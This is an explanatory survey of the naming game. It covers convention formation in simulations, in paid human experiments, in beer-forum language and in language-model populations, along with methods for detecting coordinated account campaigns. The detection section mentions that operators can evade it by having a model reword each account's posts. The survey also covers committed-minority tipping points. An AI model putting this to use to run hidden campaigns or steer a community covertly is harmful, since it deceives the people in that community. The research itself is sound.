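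1. The speaker picks a word at random from its inventory and says it. If the inventory is empty, the speaker invents a new word and keeps it.
2. If the hearer already has the word, the conversation is a success, and both agents delete every other word from their inventories.
3. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the conversation is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its inventory.

The agents keep no record of which words have worked best, and nobody tracks how popular a word is. "Success" means only that the hearer already had the word.

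Here is a complete game between four agents, P, Q, R and S, that need a word for a sensor's slow error. The last four columns list each agent's inventory after the conversation.

| Step | Speaker to hearer | Word | Result | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P to Q | wobble (new) | failure | wobble | wobble | – | – |
| 2 | R to S | drift (new) | failure | wobble | wobble | drift | drift |
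| 3 | P to R | wobble | failure | wobble | wobble | drift, wobble | drift |
| 4 | S to Q | drift | failure | wobble | wobble, drift | drift, wobble | drift |
| 5 | R to Q | drift | success | wobble | drift | drift | drift |
| 6 | Q to P | drift | failure | wobble, drift | drift | drift | drift |
| 7 | S to P | drift | success | drift | drift | drift | drift |

This game was decided at step 5, when R had two words and was equally likely to say either. If R had said "wobble", then P, Q and R would all have held only "wobble" and S only "drift", and the group would probably have settled on "wobble". Nothing can change after step 7, because every agent holds the same single word.

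### From many words to one

With 1,000 agents, the same rules produce a long period of apparent disorder. An agent invents a word only if it is the speaker in its first conversation, which happens half the time, so the population invents about 500 words for one object. After that, agents invent no more words, and the number of different words stays almost level for a long time. Their inventories keep growing, though, because nearly every conversation fails and each failure adds a word to one agent's inventory.

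The success rate rises slowly during this period. In simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues, it was close to 3t/N², where t is the number of conversations so far and N is the number of agents. For 1,000 agents and 10,000 conversations, this gives 3%. By then the average agent has taken part in 20 conversations, and almost all of them have failed.

Then one word takes over quickly. A speaker that uses the most widespread word is more likely to meet a hearer who knows it, and each success removes rival words from both agents' inventories. This makes the widespread word more dominant and the next success more likely. With N agents, the number of conversations in the takeover grows as N^1.25, while the number in the whole game grows as N^1.5. Ignoring constants, the takeover's share of the game is therefore N^−0.25, which is 0.32 for 100 agents and 0.10 for 10,000. Agreement will therefore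 look more sudden in a larger population to someone who follows the whole game.

These smooth descriptions are averages over many runs, and single runs are irregular. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, found that the agents within one run tend to settle at about the same time, but this time can vary a lot from run to run. The time at which inventories are fullest is a poor predictor of when agreement will come, so an observer who follows a single population can't tell from the early stages how much longer it will take.

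The agents are certain to agree on one word eventually. From any state, there is some chance that one agent speaks twice to each of the others and says the same word every time. Each hearer knows the word after the first conversation and knows only that word after the second. This chance is tiny, but the game continues indefinitely, so the probability of never agreeing is zero. Researchers measured the time to agreement in simulations because this proof gives no useful estimate of it.

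### Larger populations and sparser networks

In a population of N agents, the number of conversations needed to reach agreement grows roughly as N^1.5, and so does the peak total number of words across all inventories. If the population becomes four times as large, agreement takes about eight times as many conversations. Each agent then takes part in about twice as many conversations and has to store about twice as many words at the peak.

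A short argument explains the growth in memory. Suppose that at the peak each agent holds k words on average, out of N/2 in circulation. The hearer then knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the total, and a success removes about 2k words, since two agents clear their lists. The total stops growing when gains and losses balance:

1 − 2k/N = (2k/N) × 2k

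For a large population, the second term on the left is negligible. This leaves 4k² ≈ N, so k grows as the square root of N. The argument assumes that the words are spread evenly over the inventories, which is only roughly true.

So far, any agent could meet any other. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) compares this case with populations in which each agent can talk only to certain others.

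| Who can talk to whom | Total words held at the peak | Conversations until agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with anyone | N^1.5 | N^1.5 |
| Neighbours on a line | N | N^3 |
| Neighbours on a square grid | N | N^2 |
| Random networks, with or without hubs | N | about N^1.4 |

On a line or grid, neighbours meet repeatedly and soon agree, so the population splits into patches that each have their own word. The borders between patches wander until one patch has absorbed the rest. Agents need little memory. On a line they never hold more than two words, but doubling the population multiplies the time to reach agreement by eight. Adding a few long-distance links is enough to bring this back down to growth of N^1.5. The patches are the most instructive part for anyone looking at a real community, because most conversations succeed and every small group has a settled word while the population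 as a whole is still far from agreement.

How an agent's number of links affects its influence depends on how agents communicate. Baronchelli (2010), in *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game*, gave each agent its own word at the start and recorded whose word won. When agents spoke in pairs, an agent's chance of winning fell in proportion to its number of links, because well-connected agents are mostly hearers. When a speaker instead addressed all its neighbours at once, the chance rose in proportion to the number of links. A forum post resembles the second case, so a widely read account could have much more influence on a forum than a well-connected agent has in the pairwise game.

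### Two words and a committed minority

Near the end of a game usually only two words are left, and this final contest is simple enough for equations. Call the words A and B. Let n_A be the fraction of agents that hold only A, n_B the fraction that hold only B, and n_AB the fraction that hold both. If anyone can meet anyone and the population is very large, the fractions change at these rates, with N conversations as the unit of time:

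dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB

The first term covers meetings between an A agent and a B agent, in which the hearer learns a second word. The second covers meetings between two agents that hold both words, after which both agents keep only the same single word. The third is the net effect of meetings between agents with one word and agents with two.

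Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(n_A − n_B)/dt = n_AB (n_A − n_B)

so whichever word is ahead pulls further ahead for as long as some agents hold both. The two words can balance, with about 38% of agents on each and 24% holding both, but the smallest disturbance tips the population to one side. Physicists call this symmetry breaking: the rules treat A and B exactly alike, and the population still ends up with just one of them. In a finite population chance provides the disturbance. The equations also apply when two groups that have each settled on a word merge. The larger group's word should win, and the simulations by Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels confirm that upsets become rarer as the merged population grows.

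Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, added agents that always say A and never take up B. They make up a fraction p of the population, and everyone else starts with only B. The equations become:

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB − p n_B

The new term in the second line describes B agents that hear A from a committed agent and then hold both words. The new term in the first line describes agents with both words that drop B after a successful exchange with a committed agent. In these exchanges, an agent with both words always succeeds as the hearer and succeeds half the time as the speaker, which gives the factor 3/2.

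To find where the population can come to rest, Xie and colleagues set both rates to zero. One solution is always n_B = 0, where everybody has adopted A. Any others must satisfy

z³ − (2 − p/2) z + 1 + p/2 = 0

where z is the square root of n_B. Without committed agents (p = 0), this has the solutions z = 1 and z = 0.618 in the possible range. The first is the untouched majority, with n_B = 1. The second gives n_B = 0.38, the balance point between the words. If the majority slips past this point, it collapses. As p grows, the majority's resting place and the tipping point move towards each other. With 5% committed agents, about 89% of the population still holds only B. At p = 0.0979 the two points meet, with 65% still on B, and beyond that they no longer exist. The only resting place left is complete agreement on A.

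This is the origin of the often-quoted figure of 10%. At the threshold, B's share drops abruptly from 65% to nothing. In a finite population the committed agents eventually win by chance even below the threshold, but the waiting time grows exponentially with N, so in a large population this practically never happens. Above the threshold the waiting time grows only as the logarithm of N, so they win fairly soon even in a large population.

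The critical share of committed agents depends on the model's assumptions that everyone can meet everyone, all agents speak equally often, neither word is better than the other, and a single success is enough to make an ordinary agent drop a rival word. On sparse random networks, Xie and colleagues found a similar transition at a slightly lower p. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) let agents differ in how often they communicate. They found that only a tenth as many committed agents are needed if they are very active as if they are chosen at random, and that divisions between communities make an established consensus harder to overturn. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that the critical share ranges from 10% to 40% across models.

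Xie and colleagues mention as a precedent that the American civil-rights movement began soon after African Americans passed 10% of the population. The comparison is loose, because belonging to a group doesn't mean always voicing one opinion and never adopting another. Agents whose operator has told them always to use a certain word fit the model much better. A single operator could supply the whole minority, and may need only a small share of all accounts if its own post far more than others do. But a takeover by a small group doesn't prove that anyone was committed. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) points out that any minority has some chance of winning in the Moran process, a model from population genetics in which individuals copy one another at random.

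### What an observer should see

An observer sees the words agents say but not their inventories. In the four-agent game, the log would be "wobble, drift, wobble, drift, drift, drift, drift". In a larger game, the log should first fill with competing names for the same thing, most of which should later disappear within a short time as one name spreads. Seeing this requires counting the names for one particular thing, because a single term barely affects scores for a whole vocabulary.

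If the names are equally good, independent runs should also have different winners. This prediction better distinguishes agents that influence one another from agents that don't. If 24 copies of a model each choose independently between two names with equal probability, the chance that they all choose the same one is about 1 in 8 million. So if several runs each end in full agreement, some on the first name and some on the second, the agents' choices almost certainly depended on one another.

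Agents that settle on one word need not have had a common aim. In the voter model, an older model of opinion, each agent adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, and the population also becomes unanimous, on different opinions in different runs. Xie and colleagues note that, from an even start, the naming game with two words takes a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents, N, while the voter model takes a time proportional to N. For 1,000 agents, those times are about 7 and 1,000, ignoring constants. Speed could in principle distinguish the two models, but an observer would have to know which agents had read which others, and how often.

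The opposite result, in which the same word wins every run, is ambiguous. The agents may never have influenced one another and may have taken the word from a common source. Or they may have played a naming game in which they already favored one name. Even a slight preference in each agent can decide the outcome for a large population. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulations based on language models' choices, the same word of a pair won every run that reached agreement once the population exceeded a certain size.

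Words invented earlier are also more likely to win. In games with 1,000 agents, Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels found that a word's chance of winning fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 150 conversations before it was invented. The agent that coined the winning word may therefore just have been early. When every agent began with a different word, which removes this advantage, the population still settled on one.

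### Where the model stops applying

The naming game assumes one known object, feedback on success and conversations that nobody can decline. An open forum has none of these, so a narrowing vocabulary there is not by itself a sign that agents are playing a naming game. The assumptions are not equally important, and researchers have tested the game without some of them.

The most important simplification in the minimal naming game is that it has only one object. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* points out that agents in the original experiments could observe a set of different objects, whereas in the minimal game they all refer to the same one. The minimal game also rules out homonyms, words with more than one meaning. With these simplifications, two agents that share a word also share its meaning. On a forum, one agent may use "drift" to mean a sensor's slow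 error and another to mean a change in its own instructions, but the rules of the game would still count their exchange as a success.

The game uses two kinds of feedback. The hearer has to find out which object the speaker meant, for example because the speaker points to it after a failure. The speaker also learns whether the hearer knew the word, but agreement doesn't require this. When Baronchelli changed the rules so that only the hearer deletes its other words after a success, the time to agreement still grew as N^1.5. If only the speaker deletes, it grows as about N². Agents can therefore agree on a word without ever learning whether anyone understood them. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* warns that this probably holds only because the model has no homonyms, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) gives the same condition. On a forum, an agent may learn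 from upvotes that readers liked a post, but rarely whether they understood a particular word in it.

The population also reaches agreement when a speaker addresses all its neighbours instead of a single partner. In every version described so far, someone who hears a new word has to store it. *Consequence of reputation in an open-ended Naming Game* (2008) argues that this is realistic only if speakers and hearers have fixed roles, like teachers and pupils. It also notes that new words can appear only at the very start of the minimal game. On a forum, agents can skip a post or ignore its wording, and new names can appear at any time.

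The game also requires agents to give up rival words after a success, and here the theory gives a definite limit. Suppose that after a success the two agents delete their other words only with probability β. The lead of one word over the other then changes as

d(n_A − n_B)/dt = ½ (3β − 1) n_AB (n_A − n_B)

If β is above 1/3, the leading word pulls ahead as before. If β is below 1/3, any lead shrinks, and in a large population both words stay in use indefinitely. When only hearers delete words, the threshold rises to 1/2. Forum readers who take up a new word but seldom abandon the old one would keep using both, no matter how much of each other's writing they read.

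## Human evidence: laboratory conventions, forum language and coordinated accounts

Simulated agents in the naming game follow rules that people may not, so researchers have paid volunteers to play it. Others have studied how vocabulary changes on real forums and how hidden campaigns write on social media. This section starts with the laboratory studies because only they control what people gain by matching one another.

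### Naming a face for money

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited about 500 people online and asked them to name a photograph of a face, which stayed the same throughout the game. In each round, the software paired two members of a group, who had 20 seconds to type a name without seeing each other's answers. If the names matched, each player gained 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. Each then saw what the other had typed and moved on to another partner. Participants didn't know how large their group was or whom they were playing with, and they earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

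The groups differed in who could meet whom. In some, participants were placed along a line and could meet only the two nearest people on each side. In others, each participant could meet four people chosen at random, and in the rest, anyone could meet anyone. The main games had 24 or 48 players. One additional game, in which anyone could meet anyone, had 96.

On the line, neighbours agreed quickly. In some games half of all pairs matched as early as round 4, but after 25 rounds the success rate was still no higher than 75%. On average, only 30% of the group used the most popular name. The random networks ended similarly, with an average of 33%. Both results resemble the patches that the theory predicts for sparse networks. In theory one word eventually wins, so some of these groups might have agreed in a longer game.

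When anyone could be paired with anyone, people failed more often at first because they rarely met the same partner twice. This also kept small groups from becoming attached to their own names. In the 24-player games, one name passed 60% by round 12, and everyone had adopted it by rounds 20 to 22. The group of 96 took about as long to agree. Across all such games, the winning name reached an average of 96% of the group.

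Three results are evidence against the idea that players agreed because one name suited the face or was in the news that week. In every game with free choice of names, participants proposed more different names than there were players. Centola and Baronchelli also ran games in which participants had to choose from ten popular American girls' names, listed in a different random order for each person, and the results looked the same. The difference between networks is, if anything, better evidence, because if most people had thought of the same name independently, the groups on a line would have agreed on it too.

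The names that won in these experiments are close to conventions in David Lewis's sense. Other names would have worked equally well, and each player had a reason to use the name the others used. Players also learned what to expect. In a survey after some of the games, every respondent from the fully mixed groups knew the most popular name, but none knew how many people used it, so the players can hardly have had the common knowledge that Lewis's full definition requires.

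### How many people it takes to change a name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used a similar game to test the theory of committed minorities. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30, in which any two members could be paired. Players gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch. Each group also contained confederates, who followed the researchers' instructions and whom the other players couldn't identify.

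Each group first settled on a name for a face. The confederates usually typed nothing during this phase, although in two of the five trials they all typed one fixed name to speed up agreement. Once no more than two participants were not using the shared name, all the confederates began typing a different one, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended.

In each trial, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of another group of the same size. In the groups below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round, and people who tried it eventually went back to the old one. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name, and with 31% everyone did. In one trial, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

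The largest minority that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Ten groups are enough to show a sharp difference but too few to locate the threshold exactly. The often-quoted 25% comes from the experiment together with a model that puts the threshold at about 24% for large populations.

That is well above the threshold of about 10% that Xie and colleagues calculated, mainly because the two models assume people choose differently. In the naming game, hearing a new word once can be enough for a player to start using it. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes a player who remembers the last 12 or so names that partners used and says the most frequent one. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of the participants' choices, and Centola and colleagues had estimated the memory length from earlier games before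 running these.

The size of the committed minority strongly affects how likely other players are to switch. Suppose that everyone outside the minority still uses the old name, and that a player switches when at least 7 of the last 12 partners used the new one. The chance of switching is about 1 in 20,000 if 10% of the population is committed, and about 1 in 70 if 25% is. Each switch makes the new name more common for everyone else. A larger minority therefore gains converts faster than it loses them, but the few converts a small minority gains soon return to the old name.

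The threshold therefore depends on memory. In the simulations, a minority needs more than 10% of the population even when players remember only four names, and about 40% when they remember a hundred. The threshold falls below 10% if players value a match on the new name twice as much as a match on the old one. A minority also needs enough rounds to win over everyone. In simulations of 45 rounds, the average length of the experimental games, minorities between 25% and 30% don't always do so. After 20 rounds, even a minority of half the population has not.

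Centola and colleagues say they do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. It would be a mistake to predict that a phrase will take over a forum because 26% of accounts push it. Forum users seldom lose money when their wording differs from someone else's, and they may not remember, or even have read, the last dozen posts.

The experiment also shows that two causes can produce the same pattern. The confederates typed "Mary" because the researchers had told them to, which is central direction, while the other players switched to "Mary" to match their partners, which is coordination. By the end of a successful game, both groups were typing the same name, so an observer who saw only the final round could not tell which players had been instructed. The order of events would help, because the confederates all switched at once and the others switched one by one.

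### Newcomers on two beer forums

No one in a real community rewards each match, but real communities leave records that cover many years. *No Country for Old Members* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues, 2013) used such records to follow individuals' language from their first post to their last. The data came from two beer-review websites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, although some later papers describe them as coming from Reddit.

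These sites are large enough to make this kind of study possible. Stanford SNAP's *web BeerAdvocate* describes a collection of about 1.59 million reviews that 33,387 people wrote between January 1998 and November 2011. Half of the reviews have 126 words or more. But only 4,787 people, or 14%, wrote more than 50 reviews. Studies of how a person's language changes have to rely mostly on this minority, and people who write hundreds of reviews may well care more than others about sounding like the rest of the community.

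Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues measured how well a member fitted in by building a simple statistical model of the community's language for each month. The model estimates how likely each word is, given the word before it. The researchers used it to calculate how surprising a member's post was by that month's standards, taking the negative logarithm of each word's probability and averaging over the post. A word with a 1 in 8 chance of coming next scores 3 bits, and one with a 1 in 64 chance scores 6. A falling average means that the member is writing more like the community.

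One of the changes was in how members of one community referred to the smell of a beer, which they could write as either "aroma" or just "S", for smell, according to Kilgarriff's *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a short account of the research. New members' language at first differed from the community's, but they gradually learned the local expressions. Many then began adding expressions of their own and quickly taking up other people's. About a third of the way through their time on the site, their language typically stopped changing, and they kept the terms they had learned while the community adopted others.

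The later growth in distance could be mistaken for a member developing an unusual style when the member was writing as before and the community's language had changed. A single similarity score for each month can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to compare the member's posts with the member's own earlier posts as well as with the community's current ones.

Members stopped picking up new expressions about a third of the way through their time in the community, which was after about four months for someone who stayed a year and more than three years for someone who stayed ten. By the time they left, they had therefore tended to be long past responding to changes in the community's language, however much they had posted. Because members who stop picking up new expressions early are likely to leave early, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used a member's early posts to predict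 how long that member would remain active.

The prediction doesn't show that outdated language drives people away. A person who is losing interest in a site probably reads fewer posts, and would then miss the new expressions and leave sooner. The one-third figure is also an average over completed memberships. Nobody knows how long a current member will stay, so the figure can't be used to tell whether that member has reached the turning point.

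Even so, following individuals rules out the possibility that the language changed only because new people replaced old ones. That possibility often makes it hard to interpret comparisons of whole communities, such as a comparison of each year's posts. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of computer-based research on language and society, illustrates the problem with an example from Twitter. If younger users write more smileys, they may give them up as they get older, or they may belong to a generation that will always use more. Both kinds of change happened on the beer forums. Newcomers altered their own language, and the community's language kept changing partly because newer members continued to change after older ones had stopped.

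It is less clear why the newcomers changed. Readers would have understood "aroma", so newcomers had no pressing need to switch to "S". Perhaps they wanted to sound like members, or "S" was quicker to type, or they had read it so often that it came to mind first. Reviewers also rated each beer on the same fixed aspects, including aroma and taste, which gave them some shared vocabulary before they had read anyone else's review. Long-standing members of beer forums use more descriptive and fruity words for taste, which may reflect what they have learned about beer rather than about one another. The study is strong evidence of adaptation, but it can't establish that people changed their words in order to match other members.

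Other research on forums has found motives and conditions that a naming game leaves out. *Computational Sociolinguistics* reports Hemphill and Otterbacher's finding that women on the film site IMDb wrote more like men over time, which the two researchers attributed to men's greater prestige there. In that case, one group moves towards another, rather than equals making an arbitrary choice.

*Making “fetch” happen* (2017), which examines why some nonstandard words spread and others decline, found that a word's success depends partly on how many different linguistic contexts it appears in. A word that fits into many kinds of sentence has more opportunities for use than one tied to a single phrase. A word's success is therefore weaker evidence of a social process, because the word may have spread partly because it was usable in more contexts.

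Communities on real forums tend to produce and keep more new words when they are larger and more densely connected, with less clustering into small circles and more outside contacts. This is compatible with the laboratory result that tight local neighbourhoods prevent one name from spreading everywhere, but the comparison is loose. The experiments counted how many people used one name for one face, whereas the forum research counted new words of every kind.

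### How researchers find accounts that act together

People who use the same words on a public platform may be working for someone. Centola and colleagues mention research on the 50 Cent Party, a group that reportedly receives incentives from the Chinese government to join social media discussions anonymously. Its members aim to direct attention away from shared grievances and toward subjects that celebrate the nation. Such a campaign can make topics cluster and phrases recur even if ordinary users don't change their behavior.

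Researchers who look for coordinated campaigns usually start with traces that are hard to explain by chance, such as two accounts posting almost the same text, sharing the same links, or repeatedly doing either within seconds of each other. They compare accounts rather than judging each one separately, because a paid commentator's profile can look ordinary, but it is harder to hide that 40 such profiles posted the same sentence in the same minute.

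The usual procedure turns these traces into a network:

1. Choose a trace, such as shared links, and a time window, such as one minute.
2. For every pair of accounts, calculate how similar their traces are. The simplest score is the number of times that both shared the same link within the window. Another option is TF-IDF, which gives rare links more weight than popular ones.
3. Connect two accounts if their score is above a threshold.
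4. Look for groups of connected accounts, then read what they posted.

Much of the evidence for coordination comes from the short time between posts. If two people each share the same link at a random moment in the same day, the chance that they do so within a minute of each other is about 1 in 720. If they did this with five links out of five, chance would be a very poor explanation. For near-identical text, researchers can measure n-gram overlap.

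A low threshold connects accounts that only share an interest, while a high one misses operators who vary their wording or spread their posts over several hours. Some researchers keep a fixed percentage of the strongest connections, but that rule always returns some pairs, even on a forum without any campaign. A group can also include accounts that have nothing in common, because if account A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in the same group.

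### Testing the method on known campaigns

To measure a detection method's errors, researchers need to know which accounts really belonged to a campaign. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) studied astroturfing, in which participants in a hidden campaign pretend to be ordinary citizens. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, they used campaigns that Twitter had identified and published, and looked for accounts that posted the same message, or reposted the same one, at nearly the same time.

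On average, 74% of the accounts in each campaign behaved this way, so the method would have missed about a quarter of them. The behaviour was negligible in several comparison groups of ordinary users.

This test has a weakness because Twitter decided which accounts to put on the lists. If its staff looked for synchronised posting, the campaigns they caught would contain a lot of it, and campaigns that avoided it might not be on any list. An earlier study, *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2020), took its list of accounts from court proceedings, a more independent source. It examined a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service during the 2012 presidential election. There too, traces of coordination distinguished the campaign from regular users better than the features of individual accounts did.

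A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If a platform has 100,000 accounts and 500 belong to a campaign, a method that finds 74% of the campaign accounts will identify 370. If the method also wrongly flags one in 200 ordinary accounts, it will add almost 500 more, so most of the accounts it flags will not be part of the campaign.

The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a program to distinguish the daily networks of known campaigns from those of legitimate Twitter communities. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the program finds, and is 1 for a perfect program. The program scored 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it was trained on,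 but 0.71 on activity unlike its training data, mainly because false positives increased. Activity on a new platform is also likely to be unlike the data a detector was trained on.

### Fans, news and copied jokes

Legitimate groups can produce the same traces as a campaign. Fans of a singer may agree to post a hashtag at the same moment so that it appears among the day's trends. They are coordinating, since each wants to post when the others do, but no operator runs their accounts. Thousands of strangers may post the same sentence because a petition site supplied it. People also copy some jokes word for word because the humor comes from everyone repeating them.

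News creates a different problem, because it makes independent people act at the same time. If two people each share a breaking story at a random moment in its first ten minutes, the chance that they do so within one minute of each other is 19%, compared with about 0.1% if they share it at random moments over a whole day. If 10,000 news enthusiasts share the same five big stories in their first ten minutes, about 12,000 pairs will match within a minute all five times by chance. A researcher who calculated the threshold for posts spread over the day would connect all these pairs.

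Weighting rare links more heavily reduces this problem, as does requiring matches on many different days. Reading the posts helps identify jokes and petitions. None of these steps reliably separates devoted fans from paid staff, because the difference lies in who decided what to post. To tell them apart, investigators need other evidence, such as payment records, shared login details or a court's list of accounts.

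Some of these traces would be less informative for agents. Two unrelated agents that both return to Moltbook every 30 minutes may post at the same times all day because their software started at the same minute. Copies of one model may also give nearly the same answer to the same thread. A threshold that works for people would probably connect many agents whose operators have never met. But an operator who wants to hide a campaign can have a model reword the message for each account.

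When these methods are right, they mostly detect central direction. Researchers using them observe behaviour at one time and infer a common operator, but they cannot see what an account gains by matching another. The laboratory experiments can support a claim of coordination because the researchers set the rewards and recorded every encounter. The beer study can support a claim of adaptation because it followed the same people for years. A cluster of similar accounts on its own supports neither claim, even if every account belongs to a real campaign, because accounts that obey one operator may never have read each other's posts.

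## Naming games played by language models

Language models can play much the same game as the volunteers who named a face for money, except that they earn points instead of cents. Ashery and colleagues ran the best-known version, which seems to show agents forming conventions on their own. Critics have objected that the models may have been reproducing experiments described in their training data.

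### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In the main experiments, each population had 24 agents running on the same model. At each step the software picked two of them at random, and each chose a name from a pool of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Unlike the minimal naming game, this version had no speaker or hearer, and agents couldn't invent names.

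The agents chose letters by completing a prompt about a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". The prompt contained the payoffs, the ten letters in a fresh random order, and a record of the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The model had to give the letter that would earn Player 1 the most points. Nothing in the prompt revealed that there was a group or that the partner kept changing. The instructions asked for step-by-step thinking, but they put the answer before the reason, and the software cut off the output after six tokens. The choices are therefore close to a model's immediate response to the record.

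Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have superseded all four, so the study's exact percentages may not hold for the agents people run now.

Populations of all four models reached agreement. Few pairs matched at first. Several letters were then about equally popular for a while, until one spread quickly to everyone, much as the minimal naming game predicts. Populations of three of the models agreed on a letter by population round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. In the group's later papers, a population round has as many interactions as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, 15 rounds are 360 interactions, or about 30 per agent. Human groups of the same size needed 20 to 22 rounds, although people could type any name they liked.

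Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3 in populations of up to 200 agents and with pools of up to 26 letters, and the agents still reached agreement. The larger populations took about as many population rounds as the smaller ones. In the minimal game, each agent would need roughly three times as many conversations in a population of 200 as in one of 24. But the number of competing words in that game grows with the population, whereas Ashery and colleagues used a fixed pool.

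### A preference that no single agent shows

The letters did not win equally often, which suggests that the models preferred some to others. When the pool was the whole alphabet, Llama 3 populations settled on "A", which an agent with no memory already picked far more often than any other letter. Their agreement came mostly from a common source, the agents' existing preference for "A", and little from the game itself.

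The ten-letter pool left out "A", but some letters still won more often than others. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents preferred some of these letters from the start. Llama 2 and Claude agents had no measurable preference in their first choices, yet their populations also favoured particular letters. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

Collective bias is easiest to study with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose between them about evenly, whichever model they ran on. Llama 3 agents picked M slightly less often than Q, in 48.7% of 5,000 first choices. But when agents interacted, they settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so a collective bias in Claude is not well established for this pair.

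To find where the preference came from, Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to each possible memory in an agent's first three interactions.

In the first interaction, when its memory was empty, the agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from an even split.

By the second interaction, the agent remembered one success or one failure. After a success it kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a failure it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Averaged over the four possible memories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, so it still had no detectable preference.

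The preference appears in the third interaction. Each row of the following table compares two histories that are identical except that M and Q are swapped. An agent with no preference between the letters would have the same number in both columns.

| The agent's first two interactions | Chooses its last partner's letter, if that was M | Chooses its last partner's letter, if that was Q |
|---|---|---|
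| Two failures | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A success, then a failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A failure, then a success | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two successes | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The number for M is higher in every row, and the gap is widest after two failures. An agent that had failed with both letters usually followed a partner who said M, but followed a partner who said Q less than half the time. Across all eight histories, the agent now chose M 56.3% of the time.

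This small lead grows because more agents say M, so more of the successes are on M, and an agent almost never abandons a letter that has just worked. The effect is probably larger than the table shows, because the table was calculated as if partners were equally new to the game, and more experienced partners would favour M more strongly.

Nobody knows why Llama 3.1 treats the two letters differently after a failure. The difference can apparently arise without the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training preferred one of two random strings by the second interaction, choosing it 63% of the time, up from 50.6% at the start.

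The bias makes it harder to distinguish coordination from a common source. The agents did influence one another, since no agent preferred M on its own. But they all responded to that influence with the same bias because they shared a model. Asking fresh copies of the model for their favourite letter would not have revealed the bias.

### Overturning a settled letter

Ashery and colleagues then started with populations in which every agent agreed on one letter, and added a minority of committed agents that always used the other. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that overturned the agreement.

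| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions instead of five, and their figures come from three runs per experiment instead of ten. Still, the results vary far too much between models to assume that the human threshold of about 25% applies to them. With Llama 2, the group that overturned M made up two thirds of the population. Claude's populations showed the weakest preference between the letters, and Claude was the only model for which both letters were equally hard to overturn.

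The zero for Llama 3.1 means that the agents abandoned Q without any committed agents among them. Even when every agent's memory held only successes with Q, the population soon moved to M. M may therefore not have been a convention under Lewis's fuller definition, which requires an alternative that everyone would want to follow if nearly everyone already did. Q was not such an alternative for these agents. Claude's agents come closer to the definition, because either letter could become the shared choice and persist against a small minority.

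### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged. They point to a rule in the simulation's code that makes agents discard their other words after a match, as in the minimal naming game. They argue that if the software removes the alternatives, it is trivial that the model picks the matched word again.

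Barrie and Törnberg's more general objection is data leakage: the models' training data probably included the research literature on coordination, so a model that recognises the game could reproduce the published result. They gave 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They had more difficulty predicting that everyone would agree, though many did.

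In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers defend the discarding rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that a rule that treats all words alike can't explain why particular words win.

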